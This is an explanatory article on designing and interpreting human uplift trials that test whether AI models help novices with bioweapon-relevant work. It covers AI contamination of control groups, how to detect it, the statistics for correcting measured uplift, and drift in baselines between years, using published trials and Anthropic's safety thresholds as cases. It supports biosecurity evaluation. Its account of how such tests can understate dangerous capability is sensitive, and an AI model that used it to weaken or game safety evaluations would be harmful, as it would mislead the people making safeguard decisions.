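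A fairer way to build the list is to let pilot participants search the open web with AI features hidden, then permit every site they opened, including the useless ones. During the main study, the filter should count the pages it blocks. If it blocks 15% of the pages participants try to open, the researchers should report that, because it means the list was considerably narrower than the web. They still have to make the permitted sites searchable and check that none of them has added an AI assistant.

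### A dated copy of the web

Only this design tries to recreate the web directly as it was on a fixed date. Participants get saved pages from, say, December 2023 and no access to the live web. The pages are the easier part to provide, because the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores dated copies of individual pages and the nonprofit Common Crawl publishes large collections that anyone can download.

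Participants also need a search engine for those pages, and nobody outside Google can rerun Google's ranking from 2023. A home-made search engine will probably find less than Google did. A saved copy lacks most videos, articles behind paywalls and databases that respond to queries. These gaps lower the control group's score, so this design tends to overstate uplift. If the AI group scores 60 and the control group scores 22 when it should score 30, the measured uplift is 38 points instead of 30.

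On one reading of Anthropic's wording, the baseline includes the chatbots of 2023, so the researchers would need those too. They can still run open-weights models from that year, but companies retire their hosted models. Even with the old tools, participants will have the skills and habits of 2026.

For most studies, then, a dated copy is not worthwhile. It makes more sense for a narrow written task, where specialists can check that the archive contains the relevant pages. In a long laboratory project, the missing videos alone could distort the result.

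### Two studies that kept out AI summaries

None of the main studies since 2025 reports using a permitted list or a dated copy. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the most tightly controlled of them, a laboratory trial by the research nonprofit Active Site. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. The five tasks together stood in for making a virus from its known genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to an internet group and 77 to a group that also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off.

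The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did all three, and chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.76). The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.06). An analysis that the researchers added afterwards combined all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These results make a very large effect unlikely, but they don't rule out a doubling or a slight disadvantage.

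The trial had trouble detecting an effect partly because the researchers had overestimated the baseline. From pilot work, they expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. They also assumed that 58.5% would assemble DNA and 42% would produce the virus, but only 18% and 12% did, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the core tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots or longer studies.

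Hong and colleagues took care to keep the control group from using AI. Participants used Chromebooks and phones that the study provided, and firewalls on the devices and the network blocked "all known LLM-based tools". The list of excluded tools includes AI Overviews and Reddit Answers, which are AI features inside sites that were otherwise allowed. Participants could use search engines, Wikipedia, YouTube, suppliers' websites, research databases and textbooks. They could read forums but not post on them, and the firewalls blocked chat apps. The two groups worked in separate spaces, monitoring software recorded their activity, and everyone had the same four-hour AI training before assignment.

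The paper doesn't explain how the firewalls removed Overviews while leaving Google's results in place, or whether anyone tested this during the eight weeks. It doesn't mention AI-written web pages either, so participants probably read some. In the exit survey, 65 of the 76 people in the internet group said they had never used an AI tool during the study, two had used one once, two had used one occasionally, and there were no data for the other seven. Leaving out the four who reported using AI did not change any conclusion. But the question gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot as examples, so someone who had read an AI summary on Google at home might well have answered no.

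This control group most closely resembles the internet of mid-2025 without generative AI. It differs from a 2023 baseline because YouTube, which both groups rated as their most helpful resource, had two more years of videos by 2025.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) relied more on instructions. The data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave 57 biology novices problems from eight sets of computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten of them, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific and programming backgrounds, and each worked in only one condition, usually on a single task.

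Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But they also report that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a ratio of only about 3.4. The 4.16 is probably a ratio of odds, which is how they label the interval. Odds of 17 to 83 are 3.9 times odds of 5 to 95, and rounding can explain the remaining difference. A safer claim is that AI made the novices about three and a half times as accurate. That is still a large effect and very different from Active Site's result, but answering questions at a computer is a different task from working at a bench.

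Control participants avoided AI Overviews by searching through Google's Web tab. The study's platform recorded every use of its own AI models but couldn't detect the use of a chatbot on another website, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. They think cheating was unlikely because most people on the written tasks were staff who worked in person for hourly pay, without bonuses. This argument doesn't cover the 47 people on the coding tasks. The paper also doesn't mention AI in code editors, some of which suggest code by default. If the control group had such suggestions, the study understates the uplift on coding. The suggestions can't have eliminated the difference on every task, though, because on one the AI group averaged 0.78 out of 1 and the control group 0.17.

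The materials researchers hand out can matter as much as what they block. On a long virology task, everyone received the scientific paper that described the method, and the control group scored slightly higher than the AI group (0.58 against 0.53). Zhang and colleagues think this was because participants had to read the paper rather than search for the method. This is plausible, although a single task with about 15 people can't prove it. On two public tests, by contrast, a few participants found the full questions online themselves. The researchers stopped collecting data early for one test, and for the other they asked participants not to look at the answers.

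The time limit is also part of the baseline. On a test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 27.7% and expert virologists without AI scored 22.2%. But the novices had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30. The experts could use any resource except AI models and colleagues, but the paper does not report whether their search results included AI summaries.

### Two trials with an unclear control group

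Other reports describe the control condition in only a few words. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten attempted a harmless three-day procedure with bacteria. Five had the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, and the other five had "non-AI resources from the internet only".

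On the first attempt, three of the five people in the ChatGPT group and one of the five in the internet group completed the procedure. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A chemical test then confirmed the intended product for three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the internet group. A difference of one person between groups of five is almost no evidence about uplift, and Romero-Severson and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

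The paper doesn't explain how the control group's resources were kept free of AI. By the time o1 came out, an unmodified Google results page could have contained AI Overviews. Observers stayed with the participants and might have noticed them, but the paper doesn't say whether watching for them was part of the observers' job. An expert also helped participants in both groups when they got stuck, so the control group's success rate overstates how often someone working alone would succeed. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn against treating that rate as a ground truth.

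They recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, since a trial can't measure much benefit from AI if people succeed without it. They suggest making easy tasks harder by adding obstacles such as mislabelled samples or missing materials. The Active Site trial shows the risk of taking this too far. When nearly everyone in both groups fails, the results reveal little about the difference between them. Artificial obstacles also make the baseline harder to interpret. If 5% of people succeed despite mislabelled samples, that figure doesn't show how many would succeed in an ordinary laboratory.

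Anthropic's planning trials matter more for policy, because the company used them to decide on safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes the trials, in which groups of 8 to 10 outside participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic reports uplifts of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4, and says every participant's plan contained critical failures.

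Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below the lower limit, but close enough that Anthropic could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards. The control group's 25% therefore mattered a lot, because if AI help had raised it by even a few points, the uplift would have looked smaller and the model safer than they were.

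The system card doesn't say whether that happened. It states that Anthropic measures success relative to tools available in 2023, but describes the control group's tools only as "basic internet resources", with no mention of AI summaries, blocked sites or supervision. It adds that participants "could use any software tools", but doesn't specify whether this applied to the control group or included programs with AI features. The trial could have used Google as it was in spring 2025 or a carefully restricted internet, and only the restricted internet would have come close to the stated 2023 baseline.

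Two other Anthropic baselines have the same gap. To judge how well its models answer questions about biological weapons, Anthropic compares them with novices, intermediates and experts who took the test in summer 2024, a few months after AI Overviews reached US users. It does not specify in the system card what those people could look up. For its eight-person laboratory trial in 2024, Anthropic says only that some participants were limited to the internet. Later system cards need the same scrutiny, since a new model's ratio means little without a description of the control group.

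| Study | AI summaries | AI in other tools | Probable baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Blocked by firewalls, method unexplained | Known AI tools blocked on study devices | Mid-2025 without generative AI |
| Zhang and colleagues | Avoided through Google's Web tab | Chatbots forbidden, code editors not mentioned | Today's tools without generative AI, if people complied |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Not mentioned | "Non-AI resources" only, no method given | Unclear |
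| Anthropic, Opus 4 trial | Not mentioned | "Any software tools" allowed, AI features not mentioned | Unclear |

### What a report should state

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that researchers report how they tried to prevent rule-breaking and contamination, document notable cases and discuss how these may have affected the results. Readers also need the details below to work out which baseline a study used. Most take one sentence each, and none would reveal anything dangerous about the task, except perhaps some of the materials.

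1. The intended baseline, in words that match the threshold: a fixed date, today's tools, or today's tools without generative AI. If it is a fixed date, the report should give the day and state whether that year's chatbots count.
2. The dates of the first and last control sessions, since the internet changes during a study.
3. The search engines, the country, and the filters or extensions that hid AI answers, with the result of any test of whether they worked.
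4. The list of blocked or permitted sites, and whether software, a supervisor or only an instruction enforced it.
5. The programs on the participants' devices, including code editors and office software, with their AI features and whether these were on.
6. The rule on AI-written pages, even if it is only that participants could read them.
7. Where people worked, who supervised them, and whether they could continue at home or talk to each other.
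8. Any papers, protocols or expert help that participants received.
9. The time limit, pay, bonuses and AI training in each group.
10. Any difference between the groups' internet access, apart from the model under test.
11. The number of participants who broke the rules, the number who gave no information, and the result with and without the known rule-breakers.

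## Checking for contamination and correcting the result

Even if researchers block every known chatbot, they may not know whether the control group went without AI. They still have to check what participants saw and did, estimate how much any AI help raised scores, and decide whether to adjust the measured uplift.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) is a workshop paper with 33 guidelines drawn from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. It describes contamination as likely in online studies because AI tools are freely available. It recommends tracking AI use with browser extensions, activity logs and screen recordings, and defining in measurable terms what counts as following the rules. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines makes studies better.

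### Ways to detect AI help

Browsing logs are the easiest check. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues tracked which applications participants used, how long each window was active and which documents they opened. Such records would show an hour spent on a chatbot's website but not an AI Overview, which appears on the same Google page as the ordinary results. To catch these summaries, the logging software has to save the contents of each results page as well as its address. Logs can also miss AI inside permitted programs, and they don't cover devices outside the researchers' control.

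Screen recordings show summaries, pop-up assistants and pasted text, but there is too much footage to watch in full. A control group like Active Site's, with 76 people each attending 39 four-hour sessions, would produce almost 12,000 hours of video. Researchers can have software search the video for labels such as "AI Overview", then watch a random sample to estimate how much the search missed. Even then, they can't tell whether someone read a summary or scrolled past it, and the recordings don't show what people do on their own phones.

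An observer in the room might see a participant using a phone. Romero-Severson and colleagues think researchers need to observe participants directly in any study of real laboratory work, to collect data and for safety. That is practical for ten people over three days but expensive for 76 people over eight weeks. People may also behave differently when someone is watching.

Exit questions can cover AI use on phones and at home in the evening, but they depend on memory and honesty. According to the guidelines, participants may underreport AI use because they fear looking dependent on it. Control participants who report AI use also admit to breaking a rule, and in the Active Site trial they were due a bonus for completing the protocol. Researchers can promise that an admission won't affect pay, and they can ask about specific events, such as reading an AI answer above the search results, instead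 of "AI tools" in general.

A coin toss gives participants more protection. Each person tosses a coin in private, answers yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what an individual yes means, but if 58% of the group say yes, about 16% have used AI. With 76 people the margin of error would be around 22 percentage points, so the method only works in much larger studies.

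People who leave a study early are harder to question, and some may have left because they didn't want to follow the rules. In Active Site's internet group, the seven people with no survey data had either declined the survey when they withdrew or lost contact with the researchers.

Researchers can check what participants write for signs of AI use. But a detector that wrongly flags 5% of human-written plans would flag about four honest people in a group of 76, as many as admitted using AI in the Active Site trial. It would also miss anyone who took an idea from a chatbot and put it in their own words. A distinctive mistake is better evidence than writing style, and it can show up in a laboratory notebook as well as in an essay. If AI summaries for the study's typical searches repeatedly contain the same unusual error, and control participants make it too, they may well have read the summaries.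 Before drawing that conclusion, researchers should check how often people without AI make that mistake.

AI use between sessions is the hardest to detect. Active Site prohibited study at home and gave participants no access to their assigned tools outside sessions, but participants still had their own phones. Researchers can partly check for outside use by asking a few questions about the task at the end of each session and again at the start of the next. Someone who leaves stuck and returns with a complete solution may have had help, or may have thought of it overnight.

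Researchers can use one check to test another. Suppose recordings show ten people reading AI summaries during sessions, but only four of them report it in the exit survey. The survey has then missed 60% of the verified use, and it probably misses much of the use at home too.

### Other differences between the groups

Even without contamination, the groups may differ in more than access to the model. The guidelines give the example of a treatment group that receives a structured workflow along with its AI, so nobody can tell which one helped. They recommend giving the control group the same interface with the AI features disabled. In Anthropic's Opus 4 trial, participants with Claude could also use its Research tools, so some of their advantage may have come from better searching. That part should count in the result if the threshold concerns the product people will use, but not if it concerns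 only the model's built-in knowledge.

Participants who know they have no AI may also change how hard they work. They may become discouraged, which inflates the measured uplift, or work harder to prove they can manage without AI, which reduces it. Surveys can help detect this. In the Active Site trial, both groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout, although the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

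Software changes during a study can affect either group. The guidelines recommend fixing the model version, because a company can update a hosted model without announcing it. In an essay published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, a co-author on the Active Site trial counted four frontier model launches during the trial. The AI group got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The result therefore describes a mixture of models, and participants had little time with the newest.

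Researchers can't keep a control group on one version of Google Search. If they enrol people in waves, they can compare control participants who worked before a change to Search with those who worked after it. Active Site's participants all started together, so it would be hard to distinguish the effect of a change in early August from that of six weeks' practice.

### How contamination shrinks the measured uplift

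Let C be the average score the control group would have had under its intended rules, and T the average score of the group with the model. The true uplift is T − C. If AI help gives control participants, on average, a share s of that benefit, their score becomes

C + s(T − C)

and the measured difference is

T − [C + s(T − C)] = (1 − s)(T − C).

With s = 0.3, the study measures only 70% of the true uplift. To correct the result, researchers divide the measured uplift by 1 − s, so a measured uplift of 21 points becomes 21/0.7 = 30 points.

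The share s depends on how many people used AI and how much it helped them. If 40% of the control group secretly used a chatbot and each got half the model's benefit, s is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. It would also be 0.2 if everyone read AI summaries and got a fifth of the benefit. Logs and surveys can help estimate how many people used AI, but they provide little information about how much it helped them.

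Comparing the ordinary control group with one more strictly blocked from using AI gives a more direct estimate of s. If the strictly blocked group averages 25, the ordinary control group 33 and the AI group 63, then s = (33 − 25)/(63 − 25), or about 0.21. With 50 people in each group and a standard deviation of 20 points, the 8-point gap between the control groups has a margin of error of about 8 points, so s could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.4.

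The formula itself always holds, because s simply expresses the control group's gain as a share of the model's benefit. The assumptions come in when researchers estimate s from records of AI use:

- People who broke the rules would have benefited from AI about as much as everyone else. This fails if they were mostly people who were badly stuck.
- Researchers can judge how the AI help in the control group compares with the model under test. Reading one AI summary is very different from working with a chatbot for an hour.
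- The treatment group did not get the same stray help. If it also used AI summaries, T includes their effect, and the corrected figure measures the model and the summaries together.

The share can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It exceeds 1 if control participants secretly use a better model than the one under test. It is negative if AI summaries mislead them so often that they score below C, the score they would have had without AI. The study then overstates the uplift. An s near zero can result from large effects that cancel out, if summaries helped half the group and misled the other half.

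### What contamination could have done to Anthropic's result

In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, the control group scored 25% ± 13% and the group with the model scored 63% ± 13%. The company reports a ratio of 2.53, below the limit of 2.8 for acceptable risk. Suppose the 25% came from people with no AI help, and Anthropic repeated the trial with a control group that received 30% of the model's benefit. The control score would rise by 0.3 × 38 = 11.4 points to 36.4%, and the ratio would fall to 1.73. That is about what Anthropic measured for Sonnet 4 (1.70), which it released without the stronger safeguards.

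| Share s | Control score | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 38.0 points | 2.52 |
| 0.1 | 28.8% | 34.2 points | 2.19 |
| 0.2 | 32.6% | 30.4 points | 1.93 |
| 0.3 | 36.4% | 26.6 points | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 44.0% | 19.0 points | 1.43 |

The 25% may already have included some AI help, which would be more worrying. If AI had added 2.5 points, the control score without it would be 22.5% and the ratio would be 2.8, at the limit. If AI had added 12.4 points, the ratio would be 5, Anthropic's upper limit. There is no evidence that either happened, and Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards to Opus 4 anyway. The Sonnet 4 decision was less sensitive to contamination, because AI would have had to add 10 points to the control score for the corrected ratio to reach 2.8.

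Contamination could also have lowered the control group's score. If misleading summaries had reduced it by 3.5 points, the clean score would be 28.5% and Opus 4's ratio only 2.21.

Random error in such a small trial is as large as most of these shifts. Anthropic's account of the trial doesn't define the ±13. If it is the standard deviation among participants, and each group had nine people, the 95% range for the ratio is about 1.8 to 4.1. If it is already a 95% margin for each average, the range is about 1.6 to 5.4. Both ranges include the limit of 2.8, so even with a clean control group the trial couldn't have shown whether Opus 4 was above or below it. A larger trial would narrow the range but not remove the contamination. With 900 people per group, an 11.4-point error in the control score would be far larger than the random error.

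### Why ratios and differences react differently

Contamination reduces a difference by the fraction s whatever the baseline, but it reduces larger ratios by a larger fraction. If the true ratio is R, the study measures R/(1 + s(R − 1)). Suppose a model raises the success rate from 2% to 20%, a difference of 18 points and a ratio of 10. With s = 0.1, the difference falls to 16.2 points and the ratio falls to 5.3. A study that uses a ratio threshold therefore needs an especially clean control group when few people succeed without AI.

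Improvements that reach both groups can lower the ratio without changing the difference. If better videos added 10 points to both scores in Anthropic's trial, the ratio would fall from 2.52 to 2.09, while the difference would stay at 38 points. The model would look less dangerous by the ratio, even though it still added as many points.

Because scores can't exceed 100%, a high control score can also make a ratio threshold impossible to reach. With the control group at 36.4%, even a perfect score would be only 2.75 times as high, so no model could exceed Anthropic's 2.8 limit. In the actual trial, the control group scored 25%, so a perfect score would have given a ratio of 4, below the upper limit of 5. Anthropic's alternative criterion for significant risk was a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which presumably means 80 percentage points, but a model could have added at most 75. Before a trial starts,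 researchers should check that a model could still cross the thresholds at the highest control score they consider plausible.

### Analysing everyone as assigned, or estimating the effect among compliers

An as-assigned analysis, which statisticians call intention-to-treat, keeps all participants in their randomly assigned groups, even if some break the rules. The alternative is to estimate the effect among compliers, the people who would use the AI if assigned to it and avoid it if not. The guidelines recommend the as-assigned result as the main one and the complier estimate as a check.

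Suppose 95% of the AI group and 15% of the control group used AI, and the AI group scored 12 points higher. Assignment changed the rate of AI use by 80 percentage points, so the estimated effect among compliers is 12/0.8 = 15 points. If everyone in the AI group uses the model, and rule-breakers in the control group get its full benefit, this is the same as dividing by 1 − s. The method assumes that assignment affects scores only through AI use, and that nobody does the opposite of what they were told. It also requires a clear line between users and non-users, which is hard to draw for people who read AI summaries. Counting them all as full users would overcorrect, while counting them all as non-users would ignore any help they got.

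Removing known rule-breakers from the control group does not give the complier effect, because the analysis still includes similar people in the AI group who would have broken the rule if assigned to the control group. If rule-breakers tend to be the most determined participants, removing them weakens only the control group and makes the model look more helpful.

The Active Site trial shows how much a result can depend on which participants are analyzed. Among everyone assigned, the AI group's lead of about 14 percentage points at growing cells was not statistically significant. Among the 64 people in each group who met the trial's attendance and participation rules, the lead was 17 points (79.7% against 62.5%) and was significant (p = 0.025). This subset was chosen by participation rather than contamination, but the comparison has a similar weakness because access to AI may have affected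 who kept coming.

The two analyses also correspond to different baselines. The complier estimate removes the effect of stray AI use, so it comes closest to comparing the model with today's tools without generative AI. It can't compare the model with the internet of 2021 or 2023, because compliers still use today's websites. The as-assigned result compares the model with the tools the control group actually used. It matches the current baseline only if control participants could use other AI as freely as the public does.

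For weapons thresholds, the as-assigned result is not the cautious choice. People who don't follow their assignment usually make the measured effect smaller, which guards against approving a useless drug in a drug trial but makes a dangerous model look safer in a safety test. The as-assigned result also includes people who barely use the AI they receive. In the Active Site trial, use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. An attacker who chose to use a model would presumably use it more than the least active participants did, so a safety decision should give the complier estimate at least as much weight as the as-assigned result.

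### When no uplift appears

If the two groups score about the same, AI help may have raised the control group's results, or the treatment may have been weak, for example because the model gave poor advice or participants used it badly. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need records from both groups and a pilot group that reliably had no AI.

| Check | If the control group was contaminated | If the treatment was weak |
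|---|---|---|
| Control group compared with the pilot group | Higher score | Similar score |
| AI group compared with the pilot group | Much higher score | Similar score |
| Control group's recordings | Many relevant AI answers | Few |
| AI group's transcripts | Mostly correct advice, which people followed | Wrong advice, or little use of the model |

A null result may also mean that the task was too hard or the study too small. The guidelines recommend a significance level of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for new claims about AI's effects. A study needs about 70% more participants to have the same chance of detecting an effect at that level. The stricter level reduces false alarms, but in a safety test, missing a real effect is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

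Contamination probably doesn't explain the Active Site result. The internet group did far worse than the pilot work had suggested, whereas AI help should have made it do better. On the three core tasks together, the AI group was 1.4 percentage points behind. Contamination that only dilutes a benefit can't turn it into a disadvantage. Chance could, but the 95% interval extends only to an AI advantage of 6.9 points. If all 11 internet participants who admitted using AI or gave no information had received its full benefit, s would be 11/76, or about 0.14, and the upper end of the interval would rise only to about 8 points.

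There is better evidence that the treatment was weak. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It focuses on the DNA assembly task, the only one of the five where the AI group did worse than the internet group (15.6% against 18.4%). Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and a suitable method for joining them. This part needed no manual skill, so a good model should have been able to help.

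Hong and colleagues recorded that 56 of the 77 people in the AI group requested the correct materials, but only 12 completed the task. That suggested that most of the 56 failed because they lacked laboratory skills. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that many had requested several pieces, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 33 people used the right pieces, and four of those chose an unsuitable method. Only the remaining 29 could have succeeded at the hands-on stage, so the success rate at that stage was 12 out of 29 (41%), not 12 out of 56 (21%).

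The 41% could be too high an estimate for the whole group, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. The figures also describe only the AI group, so researchers would have to reclassify the internet group's attempts in the same way to find out whether the models' advice was worse than what people found online. Still, the transcripts show that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill can't fully explain the low success rate. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better. They expect that future studies could find more uplift.

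Participants' skill with AI may have mattered too. The METR essay points out that a trial like this measures a model's ability combined with people's ability to use it, and that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although images might have helped with troubleshooting. But neither the number of images nor the amount of AI use predicted success at growing cells, so encouraging people to use the models more might not have changed much. Interviewees told McCaslin and colleagues that access to several models may improve performance, because participants can use one to check another's answers. Active Site's participants had models from three companies, but a second model helps little if it makes the same mistake or a novice can't tell which is right.

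Future trials could separate these causes by adding a small group that receives correct written advice from an expert. If that group does much better than the internet-only group, the task is sensitive to useful help, and a null result for the AI group suggests a problem with the model's advice or how people used it. If the expert's advice makes no difference, the likely explanations are a lack of manual skill, too little time or too small a study. Specialists should also use the same scale to grade a sample of the advice in the AI group's transcripts and in any AI summaries that the control group saw.

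## Comparing results from different years

Even if no one in a control group used AI, the group's scores show only how people performed during the months of the trial. A developer testing a later model can reuse those scores or recruit a new group. Reusing them saves a lot of money. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took up four people's time for more than a year. METR also expects the trial to help people interpret later ones by providing a baseline for novices' ability.

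### Reusing an old group or recruiting a new one

An old control group shows how people performed with the internet of their time, and researchers can't collect those results again. But people weren't randomly assigned to that group or the new treatment group. The two groups may differ in education, pay, time limit and experience with AI, and different specialists may have graded them. A new control group can match the treatment group in all these ways, but its members use today's internet. Neither control group alone is enough for a fixed-date threshold.

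A change in grading can produce a large difference by itself. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet multiplied people's scores on the company's weapons-planning task by about 2.1. Three months later, it reported an uplift of 1.53 for the same model under an updated grading rubric. The newer Claude Sonnet 4 had a higher uplift under that rubric, at 1.70, but comparing this figure with the original 2.1 would suggest that it helped less.

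Old results can also be too imprecise to reuse. The Active Site trial's internet group had only five successes on the core tasks, so the 95% range for its success rate is roughly 3% to 14%. If a later trial recruited only an AI group, compared it with this old internet group, and found that 20% succeeded, the uplift could be from 6 to 17 percentage points, before counting the uncertainty in the 20%.

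### Linking an old study to a new one

A linking study measures how far the baseline has moved by giving the old task to a new internet-only group, with the same instructions, time limit and grading. But this group captures only the drift that reaches people who avoid chatbots. To measure all of Ct − C0, researchers need a second new group that may use any AI system except the one under test.

The following numbers are invented. In 2024, an internet-only group averages 25 points out of 100 on a planning task. In 2026, a new internet-only group averages 38, and a group with a new model averages 60. The 2026 graders also score the 2024 plans, which are mixed in with the new ones, without knowing which year each plan comes from. They give the old plans an average of 28.

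| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New model against the old published score | 60 − 25 | 35 |
| New model against the old plans, regraded | 60 − 28 | 32 |
| New model against the new internet-only group | 60 − 38 | 22 |
| Drift, on one grading scale | 38 − 28 | 10 |

Regrading reduces the apparent drift from 13 points to 10, but some of those 10 may come from differences between the people in the two groups. To check, researchers can give both groups a short offline task using the same printed material. If the new group also scores 3 points higher on that task, perhaps 3 of the 10 points come from the people and 7 from changes in the internet. This correction is rough, because someone who works well from a handout may search badly. It also requires the original study to have included the offline task, which is a good reason to add one to studies now.

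Pass-or-fail tasks require a much larger sample than scored tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 25% to 35%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 330 people per group. For the 10-point gap in average scores in the earlier example, they need only about 63 per group.

Recruiting more people later can't fully make up for a small first study. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the first control group needs at least 32 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point rise, however large the later group is. To detect the same rise in a success rate that starts at 25%, the first group needs about 150 people. A developer that wants to track drift should therefore recruit more control participants now than its current study requires.

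The task also has to stay secret between studies. If someone posts the questions or good answers online, later control participants may find them, and the baseline will appear to have risen more than it has.

### Anthropic's repeated control groups

Few developers have run a trial with a control group that they could later repeat. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven developers in July 2025 and listed a trial only for Anthropic. It omitted OpenAI's 2024 study with GPT-4, presumably because it counted only trials of more recent models.

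Anthropic has recruited several internet-only control groups since early 2025 for two kinds of written task. It didn't state the control groups' average scores for the virology trials in its text, but dividing the average score with the model by the reported uplift gives an estimate for two of those trials.

| Trial | Time allowed | Average without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons planning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12 hours over two days | 24% (outside participants), 27% (staff) |
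| Weapons planning, Claude 4 models | Up to two days | 25% |
| Virology protocol, Claude Opus 4 | Two days | About 27% (calculated) |
| Virology protocol, Claude Opus 4.5 | Four days | About 34% (calculated) |
| Virology protocol, Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours over three days | About 27% (read from a chart) |

The planning scores were nearly the same in both rounds, but the rubric changed between them, so the plans may still have differed in quality. The rounds were also only a few months apart.

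In the virology trials, the control group's average score rose by about 7 points between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. Anthropic attributed the rise to participants having four days instead of two, and compared each model only with its own control group. The company had decided in advance to treat an uplift of more than 2 times as an important warning sign, and the choice of control group determined whether Opus 4.5 crossed that threshold. Its uplift was 1.97 times against its own control group, but would have been about 2.4 times against the Opus 4 control group. Using the new group was right, since both groups in the later trial had four days.

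The average then apparently fell again. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview shows a new internet-only group of six people beside the older Opus 4.5 trial, which had eleven. *Section 2*, a third party's notes on the card, gives a control average of 0.27 from the chart but doesn't specify which group this describes. If it is the new one, the drop from 34% to 27% is well within chance, because with groups this small and a standard deviation of 13 points, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points.

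These results don't show whether the internet-only baseline has drifted, because Anthropic changed the rubric or the time limit when it repeated the control group. It hasn't reported giving an old task to a new group under unchanged conditions.

Anthropic's later system cards include even less information about control groups. For Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, Anthropic described only one internet-only group, made up of three chemists. Its account of the human trials for Mythos 5.1, in September, includes no such group. In that card, Anthropic also says it may omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, so more time could pass between control groups.

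### The same problem in drug trials

Medical researchers face a similar problem when an effective drug already exists and giving patients a placebo would be unethical. They run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new drug is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. *An investigation of the constancy of effect in Cochrane systematic reviews* (Duro, Julious and Ren, 2022) explains that a slightly weaker drug can be worth having if it is safer, cheaper or easier for patients to tolerate.

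Such a trial compares the new drug with the old one but doesn't measure either against a placebo. Researchers have to assume that the old drug still works as well as it did in its own placebo trial. They call this the constancy assumption. *COVID-19 vaccine trials* gives the example of a vaccine that is 95% effective over two months but 88% effective over six. Suppose a new vaccine lets through 1.5 times as many infections as this one in a six-month trial. Someone using the two-month figure would calculate that the new vaccine is 92.5% effective, when it is actually 82% effective.

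In an uplift study, the old internet corresponds to the placebo and today's tools correspond to the old drug. A new study measures T − Ct, the uplift over today's tools. To estimate T − C0, the uplift over the old internet, researchers must add an earlier estimate of the drift and assume that it still holds. Julious (2011), in *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting*, adds the condition that the patients and the main outcome should be essentially the same in both trials. A linking study uses a fixed task and fixed recruitment rules to meet this condition.

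In biocreep, the medical counterpart of risk creep, a slightly inferior drug becomes the comparator for the next generation of trials (Beryl and Vach, 2011, *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*). According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, regulators typically want a new drug to keep at least 50% of the old drug's effect. If three drugs in a row each kept exactly half of their predecessor's effect, all three would pass, but the last would have only 12.5% of the original effect. The same paper examined registered trials and concluded that the choice of margin doesn't protect against such a decline on average.

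Several of the remedies carry over:

- **Return to the original comparison.** *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the first drug's placebo trials. A fixed-date baseline does the same for AI models.
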